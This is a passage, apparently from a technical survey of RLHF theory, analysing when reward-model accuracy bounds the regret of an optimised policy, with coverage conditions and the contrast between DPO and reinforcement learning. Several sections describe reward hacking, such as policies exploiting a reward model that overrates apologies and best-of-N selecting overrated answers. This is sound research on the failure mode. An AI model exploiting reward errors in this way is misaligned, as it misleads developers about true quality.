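The condition on overrating is much harder to meet. The comparator does not depend on the reward model, so errors on its responses can cancel in the average, and a sample of good responses is enough to estimate that average. But the chosen policy depends on the scores, and nobody knows it before the optimisation, so the limit on overrating must cover every response the optimiser might return, including responses like C that are one in a million. Jin and colleagues call the overrating term spurious correlation because the policy and the errors both depend on the same data.

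### Average accuracy alone guarantees nothing

In the example, the mean absolute error is $10^{-6}$ and the regret is 0.9. If C were a trillion times rarer, the error would fall to $10^{-18}$, but C would still have the highest score and the regret would still be 0.9. For any positive bound on the average error, some reward model meets the bound and still leads to a regret of 0.9. So no function $g$ that shrinks to zero can turn average accuracy alone into a guarantee. The root mean squared error and the pairwise error also go to zero as C becomes rarer, so small values of these errors don't guarantee low regret either.

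*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical problems in RLHF, makes the same point about accuracy on the observed comparisons.

Talvitie gives an extreme case, in which the average error is exactly zero. In a simple video game, a ship gains points for hitting a target and loses a point for each bullet it fires. An agent plans its moves by simulating the game with a learned model of the screen, which is slightly wrong and sometimes generates images that the real game can never show. Data from the real game can't determine the reward for such an image, so a reward function could assign it any value and still have zero error on everything the game can produce. The planner uses those values anyway, and in Talvitie's experiments even a "perfect" reward function could make planning fail catastrophically.

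### Dividing by the smallest probability

Average accuracy does give a guarantee if no response is too rare. For a single prompt, let $\varepsilon$ now be the mean absolute error under the data distribution $\mu$, and let $\mu_{\min}$ be the smallest probability that $\mu$ gives to any response. Suppose the comparator answers $b$ and the optimiser picks a different response $c$.

1. The decomposition gives a regret of at most $|e(b)|+|e(c)|$, since the optimisation gap is at most 0.
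2. Both errors contribute to the average, so $\mu(b)|e(b)|+\mu(c)|e(c)|\le\varepsilon$.
3. Both probabilities are at least $\mu_{\min}$, so $\mu_{\min}\big(|e(b)|+|e(c)|\big)\le\varepsilon$.

Dividing by $\mu_{\min}$ gives

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}$$

If either policy randomises, its regret is an average over such pairs, so the same bound applies. Bounding the largest error by $\varepsilon/\mu_{\min}$ and then applying the $2\varepsilon$ bound would give a bound twice as large. The direct argument avoids the doubling because both errors count towards the same average.

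For the example, the bound is $10^{-6}/10^{-6}=1$, and the actual regret is 0.9. The bound is slightly higher because C's score exceeds B's by 0.1, when any smaller lead would also get C selected. If the reward model scored C just above 0.9, the mean absolute error would be about $0.9\times10^{-6}$, and the bound would be about 0.9, matching the regret. So nobody can prove a better bound from the average error and the smallest probability alone.

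This bound can be useful when there are few options. Suppose a customer-service system chooses among ten prepared replies, and each reply makes up at least 5% of the data for every kind of query. A mean absolute error of 0.002 then limits regret to 0.04. The bound is useless for free text. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is informative only if the mean absolute error is smaller than the probability of the rarest response, and the rarest texts are far too improbable for that.

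When the error is also averaged over prompts, the same division bounds the average regret over prompts, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any response to any prompt. To bound the regret on a single prompt, one must also divide by that prompt's probability.

### Do real reward models behave like the worst case?

The reward model that overrates C is a theoretical construction, and one can reasonably object that engineers do not choose the worst reward model that fits an error bound. They train neural networks, which tend to give similar scores to similar texts, and perhaps such a network would never score one response far above others like it. AISI makes the general point that infinitely many functions match the training data but differ elsewhere, and that a model's inductive biases (the preferences that come from its architecture, optimiser and other design choices) determine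 which one it learns. If those biases favour harmless errors, the worst case is a poor guide to practice.

Real optimisers aren't worst-case either, and here the objection has a theorem behind it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* considers a reward model that differs from the true reward only on a set of responses that the starting policy rarely gives. Imagine training one policy on each of the two rewards from the same start. Proposition 2 in that paper states that, up to training time $T$, the two policies never differ by more than $\delta$ in the probability they give to any set of responses, provided that the starting probability of the misrated set is at most

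$$\frac{2\delta}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest error on the set, and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector, the list of numbers the policy uses to represent a response. The reason is that, in this kind of policy, a response influences the gradient in proportion to its probability. A response that the policy almost never gives therefore has almost no influence, even when training uses exact gradients, which take every response into account.

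For the A, B, C example with $\Delta=B=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the guarantee holds only until about $T=1$, when the probability of response B has risen from 50% to just 55%. Training actually does much better than this. If the policy has a separate parameter for each response, one can solve the training equations almost exactly. In the solution, B reaches 99% at about time 135, and by then the probability of C has fallen from one in a million to about one in five million. Policy-gradient training could stop there with a regret of 0.004, even though the reward model scores C highest.

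Other ways of optimising against the same reward model give very different results:

| Optimiser | Probability of C | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximisation | 1 | 0.9 |
| Best-of-N, N = 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Best-of-N, N = 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Exact optimum with KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Exact optimum with KL penalty, β = 0.005 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Policy gradient, stopped when B reaches 99% | 0.0000002 | 0.004 |

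So the objection is right that weak optimisation may never find a rare error. But a developer can rely on this only for a particular optimiser at a particular strength, and halving $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.005 is enough to remove the protection. The policy-gradient result has further limits, some of which the paper lists. It applies to a single prompt, with exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a language model, and it requires the whole set of misrated responses to be improbable at the start.

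That last requirement fails if a reward model overrates some common feature. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that, through ordinary training, came to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until the reinforcement learning collapsed. Chat assistants presumably apologise often enough for training to pick up the pattern quickly.

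A more basic reply to the objection is that the learner doesn't have to be adversarial, because the optimiser searches for overrated responses anyway. Jin and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple learner that estimates each action's reward by averaging noisy observations of it. These estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is correct on average. For illustration, suppose one action is worth 1 and appears a million times in the data, a thousand other actions are worth 0 and appear once each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

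The mean absolute error over the data is then only about 0.0016. But each of the thousand worthless actions has a 16% chance that its single observation exceeds 1, so at least one of them is practically certain to outscore the good action. Their highest score is about 3.2 on average. The optimiser picks a worthless action and has a regret of 1, simply because of noise in the observations of rarely sampled actions. A neural network shares information between similar responses, which can average out some of this noise but can also spread one mistake over many responses, as with the apologies.

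There is evidence from real language models too. Huang and colleagues used a publicly available reward model to choose among $N$ answers to grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. As $N$ grew, accuracy improved at first and then declined, even though the reward model still gave the chosen answers high scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models with similar performance on their training distribution can assign sharply different rewards once the policy moves away from it. If two reward models on the same scale differ by 2 points on a response, at least one is wrong by at least 1 point. So ordinary training produces reward models that look accurate on their training distribution but have large errors elsewhere, though these errors may be far from the worst possible.

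Worst-case analysis seems weaker as a way of choosing between algorithms. Sriraman and Block argue that the shortcomings Huang and colleagues prove for best-of-$N$ are an artefact of the assumptions in that analysis. They point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-$N$ mostly either outperformed the more complicated, worst-case-optimal algorithm or matched it with fewer samples. They accept, however, that best-of-$N$ is open to reward hacking when $N$ is large.

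More optimistic results can be proved by assuming something about the errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising an imperfect measure of a goal ever harder depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the two, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. With a long tail, optimisation can become useless for the goal or even harmful. Earlier results of this kind assumed that the discrepancy was statistically independent of the goal, an assumption that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) removes.

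A thin tail would help, but it is an additional assumption about the reward model. A low average error does not support it, because ordinary responses dominate the average and a test set mostly misses the rare responses that make up the tail. Theorists also cannot yet derive the tail from how engineers train the model, since AISI lists the effect of design choices on behaviour outside the training distribution as an open research question.

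Attempts to predict which errors will do harm have had modest success so far. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses its theory to design a measure of ranking accuracy that leaves out mistakes likely to be harmless, counting a misranked pair only if the worse response scores at least as high as the policy's average response. The paper tests how well this measure predicts the improvement in true reward by training four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model in place of the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses, as Proposition 2 suggests, did not consistently help.

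## What preference data can establish, and what uniform accuracy would cost

The guarantees above assume a bound on the reward model's error. A developer can use statistical theory to derive one from $n$ labelled comparisons, if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and the true reward belongs to the class of functions the developer fits. But this only bounds the average error. Bounding the error uniformly also requires an assumption about responses that nobody has judged.

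### From labels to predicted preferences

The derivation begins with a class of candidate reward functions, such as all the functions a given neural network can compute with different weights. Its main assumption is realisability, which means that $r^*$ is one of the candidates. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument in an appendix, for a variant of DPO that also gives the policy a target score. The steps that concern the reward also apply to ordinary comparisons.

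Since $r^*$ is in the class, the maximum-likelihood fit $\hat r$ must make the recorded choices at least as probable as $r^*$ does. But $r^*$ generated the choices, so if there are many of them, any candidate with very different predictions will almost certainly make them less probable than $r^*$ does. The predictions of $\hat r$ are therefore almost certainly close to those of $r^*$.

Let $P^*$ be the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and let $\hat P$ be the probability that $\hat r$ predicts. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the data,

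$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat P-P^*)^2\right]\le\frac{C\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $C$ is a small constant (3 is enough), and $\mathcal N$ is the covering number of the class, the number of functions needed to approximate every candidate closely. A larger class weakens the bound because it contains more wrong candidates that might fit the labels by chance, but the right-hand side grows only logarithmically with $\mathcal N$. With $\mathcal N$ equal to a million, $\delta=0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, the right-hand side is about 0.00055, so the root mean squared error in a predicted preference is at most 0.024.

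For a reward that is linear in $d$ features, the logarithm of the class size grows roughly in proportion to $d$, as *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows with a closely related measure of size. For deep networks, however, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call most bounds of this type "too loose to be practically meaningful" in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*. Reward models predict held-out preferences far better than chance, so the looseness is a gap in the theory, not evidence that the networks fail.

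### From predicted preferences to reward gaps

Regret depends on rewards, so the next step is to turn an error in predicted preferences into an error in reward. Suppose that all rewards lie in a range of width $B$, so that no gap between two responses exceeds $B$. The Bradley-Terry curve is flattest at the largest gap, where its slope is $1/(2+e^B+e^{-B})$. An error in a reward gap is therefore at most $2+e^B+e^{-B}$ times the error in the predicted preference. Writing $\Delta$ for the gap $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$, this gives

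$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\Delta-\Delta^*)^2\right]\le\frac{C\,(2+e^B+e^{-B})^2\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}$$

The left-hand side, the mean squared error in reward differences, falls in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the root mean squared error takes four times as many labels. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler estimate of the slope, $1/(1+e^B)^2$, which makes the factor grow like $e^{4B}$ instead of $e^{2B}$.

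The next table uses the same values (a class of size one million, $\delta=0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons) and varies only the range of the rewards.

| Range $B$ | How often people choose the better response at the largest gap | Multiplier | Bound on the root mean squared error in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 518 |

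The last bound is empty, since an error in a gap can't exceed $2B$, which is 20.

The exponential factor arises because people almost always make the same choice when the gap is large, so their choices reveal little about its size. A hundred labels are plenty to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 1, because the first response should win about 50 times if the gap is 0 and about 73 times if it is better by 1. Gaps of 5 and 6 are harder to tell apart, because in 1,000 labels the worse response should win about 7 times at a gap of 5 and 2 or 3 times at a gap of 6. A more careful proof can reduce the factor from about $e^{2B}$ to about $e^B$, but no further, because a single label on a pair with gap $B$ carries only about $e^{-B}$ units of statistical information about the gap's size.

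Choosing the better response is easier than measuring the reward gap, because it doesn't require knowing whether the gap is 5 or 6. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that one response often clearly dominates another in practice, which implies a large reward range and makes the earlier guarantees for such algorithms vacuous. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the exponential factor might be unavoidable, but the paper presents what it describes as the first algorithm to avoid it. A wide reward range is therefore a serious obstacle to learning $r^*$ accurately, but perhaps not to finding a good policy.

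Recent work still starts from the same maximum-likelihood fit. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) formally protect the privacy of each user's record during this fit. They find that this protection adds a separate term to the usual statistical error in the policy's performance.

### Only an average over the judged pairs

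These bounds average the error over pairs drawn from the same distribution as the labelled pairs. In the example with responses A, B and C, the reward model that wrongly ranks C first has a mean squared error in reward differences of about $2\times10^{-6}$. A bound of the size in the table is thousands of times larger than that, so it cannot rule this model out.

The labels don't help either. C has about an 18% chance of appearing among the 200,000 responses in 100,000 pairs. If it appears once, against B, the true reward predicts that people choose B with probability 0.71, and the faulty reward model predicts 0.48. One label is too little evidence to tell which prediction is right, so if the model class contains the faulty model, maximum likelihood can easily return it.

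Realisability requires the class to include $r^*$, but excluding every function that agrees with $r^*$ on A and B and differs from it on C would also help. The average bound holds without this restriction, which is why it can't guarantee accuracy on C.

### What it would take without further assumptions

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write $50{,}000^{100}$ (about $10^{470}$) different responses of 100 tokens. Their probabilities sum to at most 1, so at least one response has probability at most about $10^{-470}$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the smallest-probability bound is then informative only if the mean absolute error is below $10^{-470}$. Since the error falls like $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of comparisons $n$, reaching that accuracy would take on the order of $10^{940}$ comparisons.

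Most of those responses are gibberish, but the bound is impractical even if we count only the sensible ones. With just ten sensible continuations at each token, there would be $10^{100}$ responses, and the bound would require about $10^{200}$ comparisons.

A better proof would not reduce the number of comparisons much either. If the class contains every possible reward function, the reward of one response gives no information about the reward of another, so a response that appears in no comparison could have any reward in the range. Accuracy on every response therefore requires each one to appear in at least one comparison. Each comparison covers two responses, so a single prompt needs at least $5\times10^{469}$ comparisons, even with noiseless labels.

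Uniform accuracy on free text therefore requires an assumption as well as data. The assumption must relate the rewards of different responses, so that labels on some responses constrain the rewards of all the others.

### Linear rewards on known features

The simplest such assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write it as

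$$r^*(x,y)=\langle\theta^*,\phi(x,y)\rangle$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describe the response and $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of $d$ weights. For a language model, one usually obtains $\phi$ by removing the last layer of a pretrained network and using what remains. Learning the reward then means learning $d$ weights, typically a few thousand, however many responses there are.

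Let $\Sigma$ be the average over labelled pairs of $vv^\top$, where $v$ is the difference between the features of the two responses. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to a constant,

$$(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\le\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}$$

where $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, and is again exponentially small in the reward range. (Where the labelled pairs don't vary in every relevant direction, a small correction term replaces the missing variation.) The left-hand side is just the mean squared error in reward differences on the labelled pairs, so up to here this is another average bound.

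Linearity then extends it to every response. For any two responses whose features differ by $v$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\hat\Delta-\Delta^*|\le\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}$$

The quantity $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ measures how unusual the difference $v$ is compared with the differences in the data. If it is at most 10 for every pair of possible responses, the error in every gap is at most 10 times the root mean squared error on the labelled pairs. This bound gives uniform accuracy and does not depend on the number $10^{470}$.

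In the running example, suppose the only feature has the value 0.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, and its true weight is 1. A linear reward model would need a negative weight to put C above B, and it would then also put A above B, contradicting the evidence from a huge number of labels. The error in the gap between B and C is always 2.25 times the error in the gap between A and B, even if C is one in a trillion.

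The assumption is much less helpful for features that hardly vary in the data. Suppose a feature is 1 if a response contains an apology and 0 otherwise, and only one pair of responses in 10,000 differs in it. If the feature is uncorrelated with the others, $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ is 100 for two responses that differ only in this feature. A root mean squared error of 0.01 on the labelled pairs then allows an error of 1 in the reward for apologising. If no pair differs in the feature, the labels do not determine its weight.

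Zhu and colleagues' main guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the average features of the comparator policy, so the data need not cover the full feature space. However, the guarantee applies to a pessimistic algorithm, not to one that simply maximises $\hat r$. They also construct a four-action problem in which maximising the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1, while the pessimistic algorithm's regret falls like $1/\sqrt n$. The true reward in this problem is exactly linear and the data cover the best action well, but a plain maximiser also needs data that determine the rewards of the bad actions.

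The bound also grows with the number of features, $d$. Zhu and colleagues prove that, over all problems with a given level of coverage, no method's worst-case regret can fall faster than in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 4,000 features and a reward range of 1, even the bound on labelled pairs is about 1 for 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 10 million.

People can supply several comparisons by ranking $K$ responses to the same prompt. The developers of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, split each ranking into all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to them. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the pairs still gives an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, though fitting the whole ranking at once is more accurate with the same labels when $n$ is large.

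All of this assumes that the features include everything people care about in unseen responses, and that each feature counts for as much in those responses as in the judged ones. It also assumes that the features stay fixed. In practice, engineers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they hold the features fixed for simplicity.

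### Links between similar responses

Qiu and colleagues try to avoid the linear assumption. For one fixed prompt, they draw a network in which each possible response is a node. Each human comparison links the two responses the rater saw. Other links join responses whose scores tend to move together across the reward functions that fine-tuning the pretrained model could produce, for instance because the responses have similar meanings.

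One estimates how an unseen response compares with a target response by following a path through this network. The path might go from the unseen response to a similar one that a rater has judged, across a comparison to a different kind of response, and on to the target. Each path accumulates uncertainty, and the one with the least total uncertainty determines how well the data settle the comparison. Qiu and colleagues treat a fully trained reward model as roughly equivalent to a system that finds these least-uncertain paths.

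The paper concludes that as the dataset grows without limit, the learned gap between any two responses converges to the true gap, uniformly over all pairs. The $2\varepsilon$ bound on regret requires this kind of accuracy. But the result gives no rate of convergence, and for a finite set of responses it is less surprising than it sounds, because unlimited random comparisons would eventually include every pair many times. The rates in the paper apply to the uncertainty about an average pair, so they can't rule out a large error on a particular pair.

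These rates depend on how quickly the uncertainty within each cluster shrinks as the responses are divided into more clusters. If it shrinks like a power of $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of clusters, the average uncertainty falls like a power of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. If it shrinks only like $1/\log M$, the bound on the average uncertainty falls like $1/\log n$, and halving the bound requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Which case describes real language is an empirical question. The analysis also assumes that raters report how strongly they prefer one response, whereas most datasets record little more than which one they chose.

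The theory assumes that unseen responses are linked strongly enough to judged ones, and that linked responses have similar true rewards. This is more flexible than assuming linearity but not obviously safer. The network may represent a proof with one false step almost identically to a correct proof, even though the flawed proof is worth much less. The learned reward model would then give the flawed proof a high reward because of its link to the correct one.

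One practical suggestion from the theory is to collect comparisons between responses that branch off from shared openings. In tests with 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks, policies trained with the resulting reward models won an average of 65% of comparisons against policies trained in the usual way. GPT-4 both labelled the data and judged the results. The results support collecting data this way, but the tests did not measure uniform accuracy.

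### When the true reward lies outside the class

If $r^*$ isn't in the class, which theorists call misspecification, the first step of the likelihood argument fails, because $\hat r$ no longer has to fit the recorded choices at least as well as $r^*$ does. With enough data, maximum likelihood approaches the candidate whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, averaged over the data. The remaining error doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

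The remaining error on the data may be tiny. Suppose that the only feature is length $\ell$, measured in hundreds of words, and that the true reward is $2\ell-\ell^2$. People prefer longer responses up to 100 words, where the reward peaks at 1, and dislike much longer ones. The judged responses have between 0 and 50 words, with every length equally common. The reward curve is nearly straight over that range, and the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1.5. Its root mean squared error in reward differences is less than 0.03, which would be hard to detect with noisy labels.

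An optimiser allowed to write up to 300 words will write 300, because the fitted line keeps rising. The true reward there is −3, so the regret against a 100-word answer is 4. The coverage condition does not reveal this problem. For the gap between 100 and 300 words, $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ is about 10. If the true reward were linear, the error in the estimated reward difference would be at most about 0.26, but it is actually 7.

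A richer class makes realisability more plausible. If this class included quadratic functions, it would contain $r^*$, and enough data would reveal the bend. But every addition also admits more functions that agree on the judged responses and disagree elsewhere. If the class contained all possible functions, the labels would place no constraint on unseen responses. Developers would like a class that contains the true reward function but is small enough for the data to determine that function everywhere. Comparisons drawn from the data distribution can show that a class is too narrow to fit the judged responses, but they can't show that the fitted function is correct on the rest.

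### A guarantee that doesn't recover the weights

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that analyses like that of Zhu and colleagues treat policy optimisation as exact, and that the coverage needed to estimate $\theta^*$ consistently is rarely available when there are many features. They therefore study the trained policy's performance directly, without requiring the learned weights to approach the true ones.

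They use algorithmic stability. A training algorithm is stable if swapping one training example for another changes the result only slightly, and a stable algorithm performs about as well on new examples as on its training examples. For $n$ training prompts, they show that the policy's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective is of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, with no explicit dependence on the number of features. Gradient ascent reaches this rate in about $n^2$ steps, and stochastic gradient ascent in about $n^4$. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agree with the predicted rate in $n$.

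This result concerns generalisation from training prompts to other prompts, and it is less relevant to learned rewards than it may seem. The analysis gives the algorithm the true reward of every response to a training prompt, so there are no comparisons and no reward model that could be wrong.

Li and colleagues still impose a uniform requirement. They assume that the true reward is linear in fixed features, and their key condition is that the features of every response to every prompt lie almost entirely within the directions that the training prompts cover. The part left over must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$, with no exception for rare responses. If the training prompts barely cover some direction, the constant in the bound becomes very large. The paper also assumes, as a regularity condition, that the responses to a prompt have linearly independent features. This allows at most $d$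 responses per prompt, or a few thousand for typical features, whereas a language model can write $10^{470}$.

Li and colleagues warn that their bounds, which rely on the linear assumption, may miss risks when human preferences are complex and non-linear. They add that people who apply the bounds in safety-critical settings without allowing for misspecification could underestimate alignment errors.

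## Average accuracy combined with coverage

Average accuracy alone doesn't guarantee low regret, and labels can't establish uniform accuracy. Most of the theory therefore combines average accuracy with coverage, a limit on how much more often a policy gives a response than the data distribution does. If the optimised policy mostly gives responses that are reasonably common in the data, a small average error on the data implies a fairly small average error under that policy.

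### From error on the data to error under a policy

Take a single prompt $x$, and suppose that the judged responses came from the reference policy. The average error under another policy $\pi$ is then the average under the reference policy of the error times the density ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|e(x,y)|=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,|e(x,y)|\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e(x,y)^2\right]}$$

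The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The second root is the root mean squared error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)$. Inside the first, one of the two factors of the density ratio turns the average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into an average under $\pi$, which gives the coverage coefficient that Huang and colleagues use:

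$$\mathcal C^{\pi}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|e(x,y)|\le\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi}(x)\,\varepsilon^2_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)}$$

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and larger for any other. (The excess over 1 is the chi-squared divergence, which some newer methods penalise in place of the KL divergence.)

In the example with responses A, B and C, the mean squared error is $10^{-6}$. The inequality gives the following bounds, with the KL divergence in nats.

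| Policy | Coverage coefficient | Bound on average error | Actual average error | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Always B | 2 | 0.0014 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C a tenth of the time, otherwise as the reference policy | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.06 |
| Always C | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 13.8 |

The bound is exact for the policy that always chooses C. Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality when the error on each response is proportional to the density ratio, and here the error and the ratio are both zero on every response except C. A policy that moves towards responses the model scores correctly, such as B, does much better than its bound.

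Applying the inequality to the comparator and to the policy obtained turns the three-term decomposition of regret into

$$\text{regret}\le\left(\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}(x)}+\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\hat\pi}(x)}\right)\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)+\text{optimisation gap}$$

If the comparator always answers B and the optimiser always answers C, this is $(1.4+1000)\times0.001-0.1$, or about 0.901, and the actual regret is 0.9. Nearly all of the 0.901 comes from the coefficient of the policy obtained, which is 1000.

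Jiang and Xie (2025) give another version of the inequality in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of learning from fixed datasets. The mean *squared* error under $\pi$ is at most the largest density ratio times the mean squared error on the data. This version bounds a more demanding quantity, but it requires the density ratio to be bounded at every response.

### Four coverage conditions

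Theorists differ in which policies they require the data to cover. The table gives the smallest constant that satisfies each coverage condition in the example when the comparator always answers B.

| Condition | Requirement | Constant in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | No policy gives any response more than $C$ times as often as the reference policy does | 1,000,000 |
| KL-ball coverage | The same, but only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy | About 68,000 for a limit of 0.69 nats |
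| Comparator coverage at every response | The comparator gives no response more than $C$ times as often as the reference policy does | 2 |
| Comparator coverage on average | The comparator's coverage coefficient is at most $C$ | 2 |

Each condition implies those below it if the comparator lies within the KL limit. Global coverage is a very strong condition. It amounts to requiring that every response have probability at least $1/C$ under the reference policy, because a policy can put all its probability on one response. With $10^{470}$ possible responses, $C$ is at least $10^{470}$.

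The example shows that KL-ball coverage may help little, even though it sounds much milder. A limit of 0.69 nats is just enough to include the comparator that always answers B, but it also admits a policy that answers C about 6.8% of the time, 68,000 times as often as the reference policy does.

The two comparator conditions differ when the comparator occasionally gives a very rare response. If it answered C once in 1,000 times and B otherwise, its largest density ratio would be 1,000, but its average ratio would be only 3. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen $N$ achieves optimal regret when the comparator's largest ratio is bounded, but a bound on the average ratio isn't enough for a tight guarantee. For win rate, Sriraman and Block use another measure of coverage, which depends only on the tail of large ratios.

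### DPO needs more coverage than reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while reinforcement learning with fresh samples needs only KL-ball coverage. They measure performance by the true reward minus the KL penalty, and they assume that the learned reward has small mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the one that the policy implies.

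The counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy never gives the third. Suppose the implied reward is 0.01 too low on both of the other responses and $\beta=0.1$. Each then has $e^{-0.01/0.1}$, or 90.5%, of the probability it should have. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. The training data never contain that response, so the error does not raise the loss. The KL divergence is infinite, so the penalised objective is minus infinity. Identity preference optimisation, a related method that also trains on recorded comparisons, can fail in the same way.

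The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term, though. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving 9.5% of the probability to a bad response lowers the expected true reward by at most 0.095. Real language models also give every text some positive probability, so the global coverage constant is finite but extremely large. If the reference policy gave the third response probability $10^{-60}$, the KL divergence would be finite, but the DPO policy would imply a reward of about 13.6 for a response whose true reward can't exceed 1.

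Reinforcement learning can fail on the same example if the reward model can give the third response an unlimited score. To rule this out, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores never exceed some $R'$ in absolute value. This condition applies to every response, but it is much weaker than uniform accuracy because it limits the scores, not the errors. Engineers can enforce it by clipping or normalising the scores, which is common practice, but DPO has no separate scores to clip.

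With bounded scores, the optimal policy for the penalised objective is within $2R'/\beta$ nats of the reference policy, and its shortfall against the best policy for that objective is of order

$$C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}$$

where $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL-ball constant at that distance and $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is the mean squared error. The result for DPO has the same form with the global constant in place of $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$. Both bounds contain the constant itself rather than its square root, because the proof changes the distribution of two responses at once and so multiplies two density ratios.

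Song and colleagues point out that the equivalence often claimed between DPO and RLHF requires DPO's implied reward to be correct on every response, which they consider unrealistic.

### No algorithm can do without coverage

A cleverer algorithm might seem able to avoid any dependence on coverage. Proposition 2.3 of Huang and colleagues rules this out. Fix a prompt, a reference policy, an algorithm, and a number $C^*$ that is at least 16 and no larger than the highest coverage coefficient any policy has. Then there are a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon^2_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)$, and a comparator with coefficient at most $C^*$, for which

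$$\text{regret}\ge\frac14\sqrt{C^*\,\varepsilon^2_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)}$$

This holds however many responses the algorithm samples and scores.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses D and E once in 10,000 times each, and otherwise gives a response worth 0. The reward model scores D and E at 0.07 and scores everything else correctly. The true values could be 0.14 for D and 0 for E, or the reverse. In either case, the reward model has a root mean squared error of about 0.001.

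An algorithm receives the same scores and the same samples in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In at least one of them, it gives the valuable response at most half the time and has a regret of at least 0.07. The comparator that always gives the valuable response has a coefficient of 10,000, so the proposition gives a lower bound of 0.025 on the regret.

The upper bound on regret contains the coverage coefficients of both the comparator and the policy obtained, while the lower bound contains only the comparator's. Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Some dependence on the comparator's coverage is therefore unavoidable, but a better optimiser can solve the problem of poor coverage of the policy obtained.

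### Whether a KL penalty secures coverage

A small KL divergence is compatible with a very large density ratio. In the example, raising the probability of C to a tenth and leaving A and B in their old proportions costs

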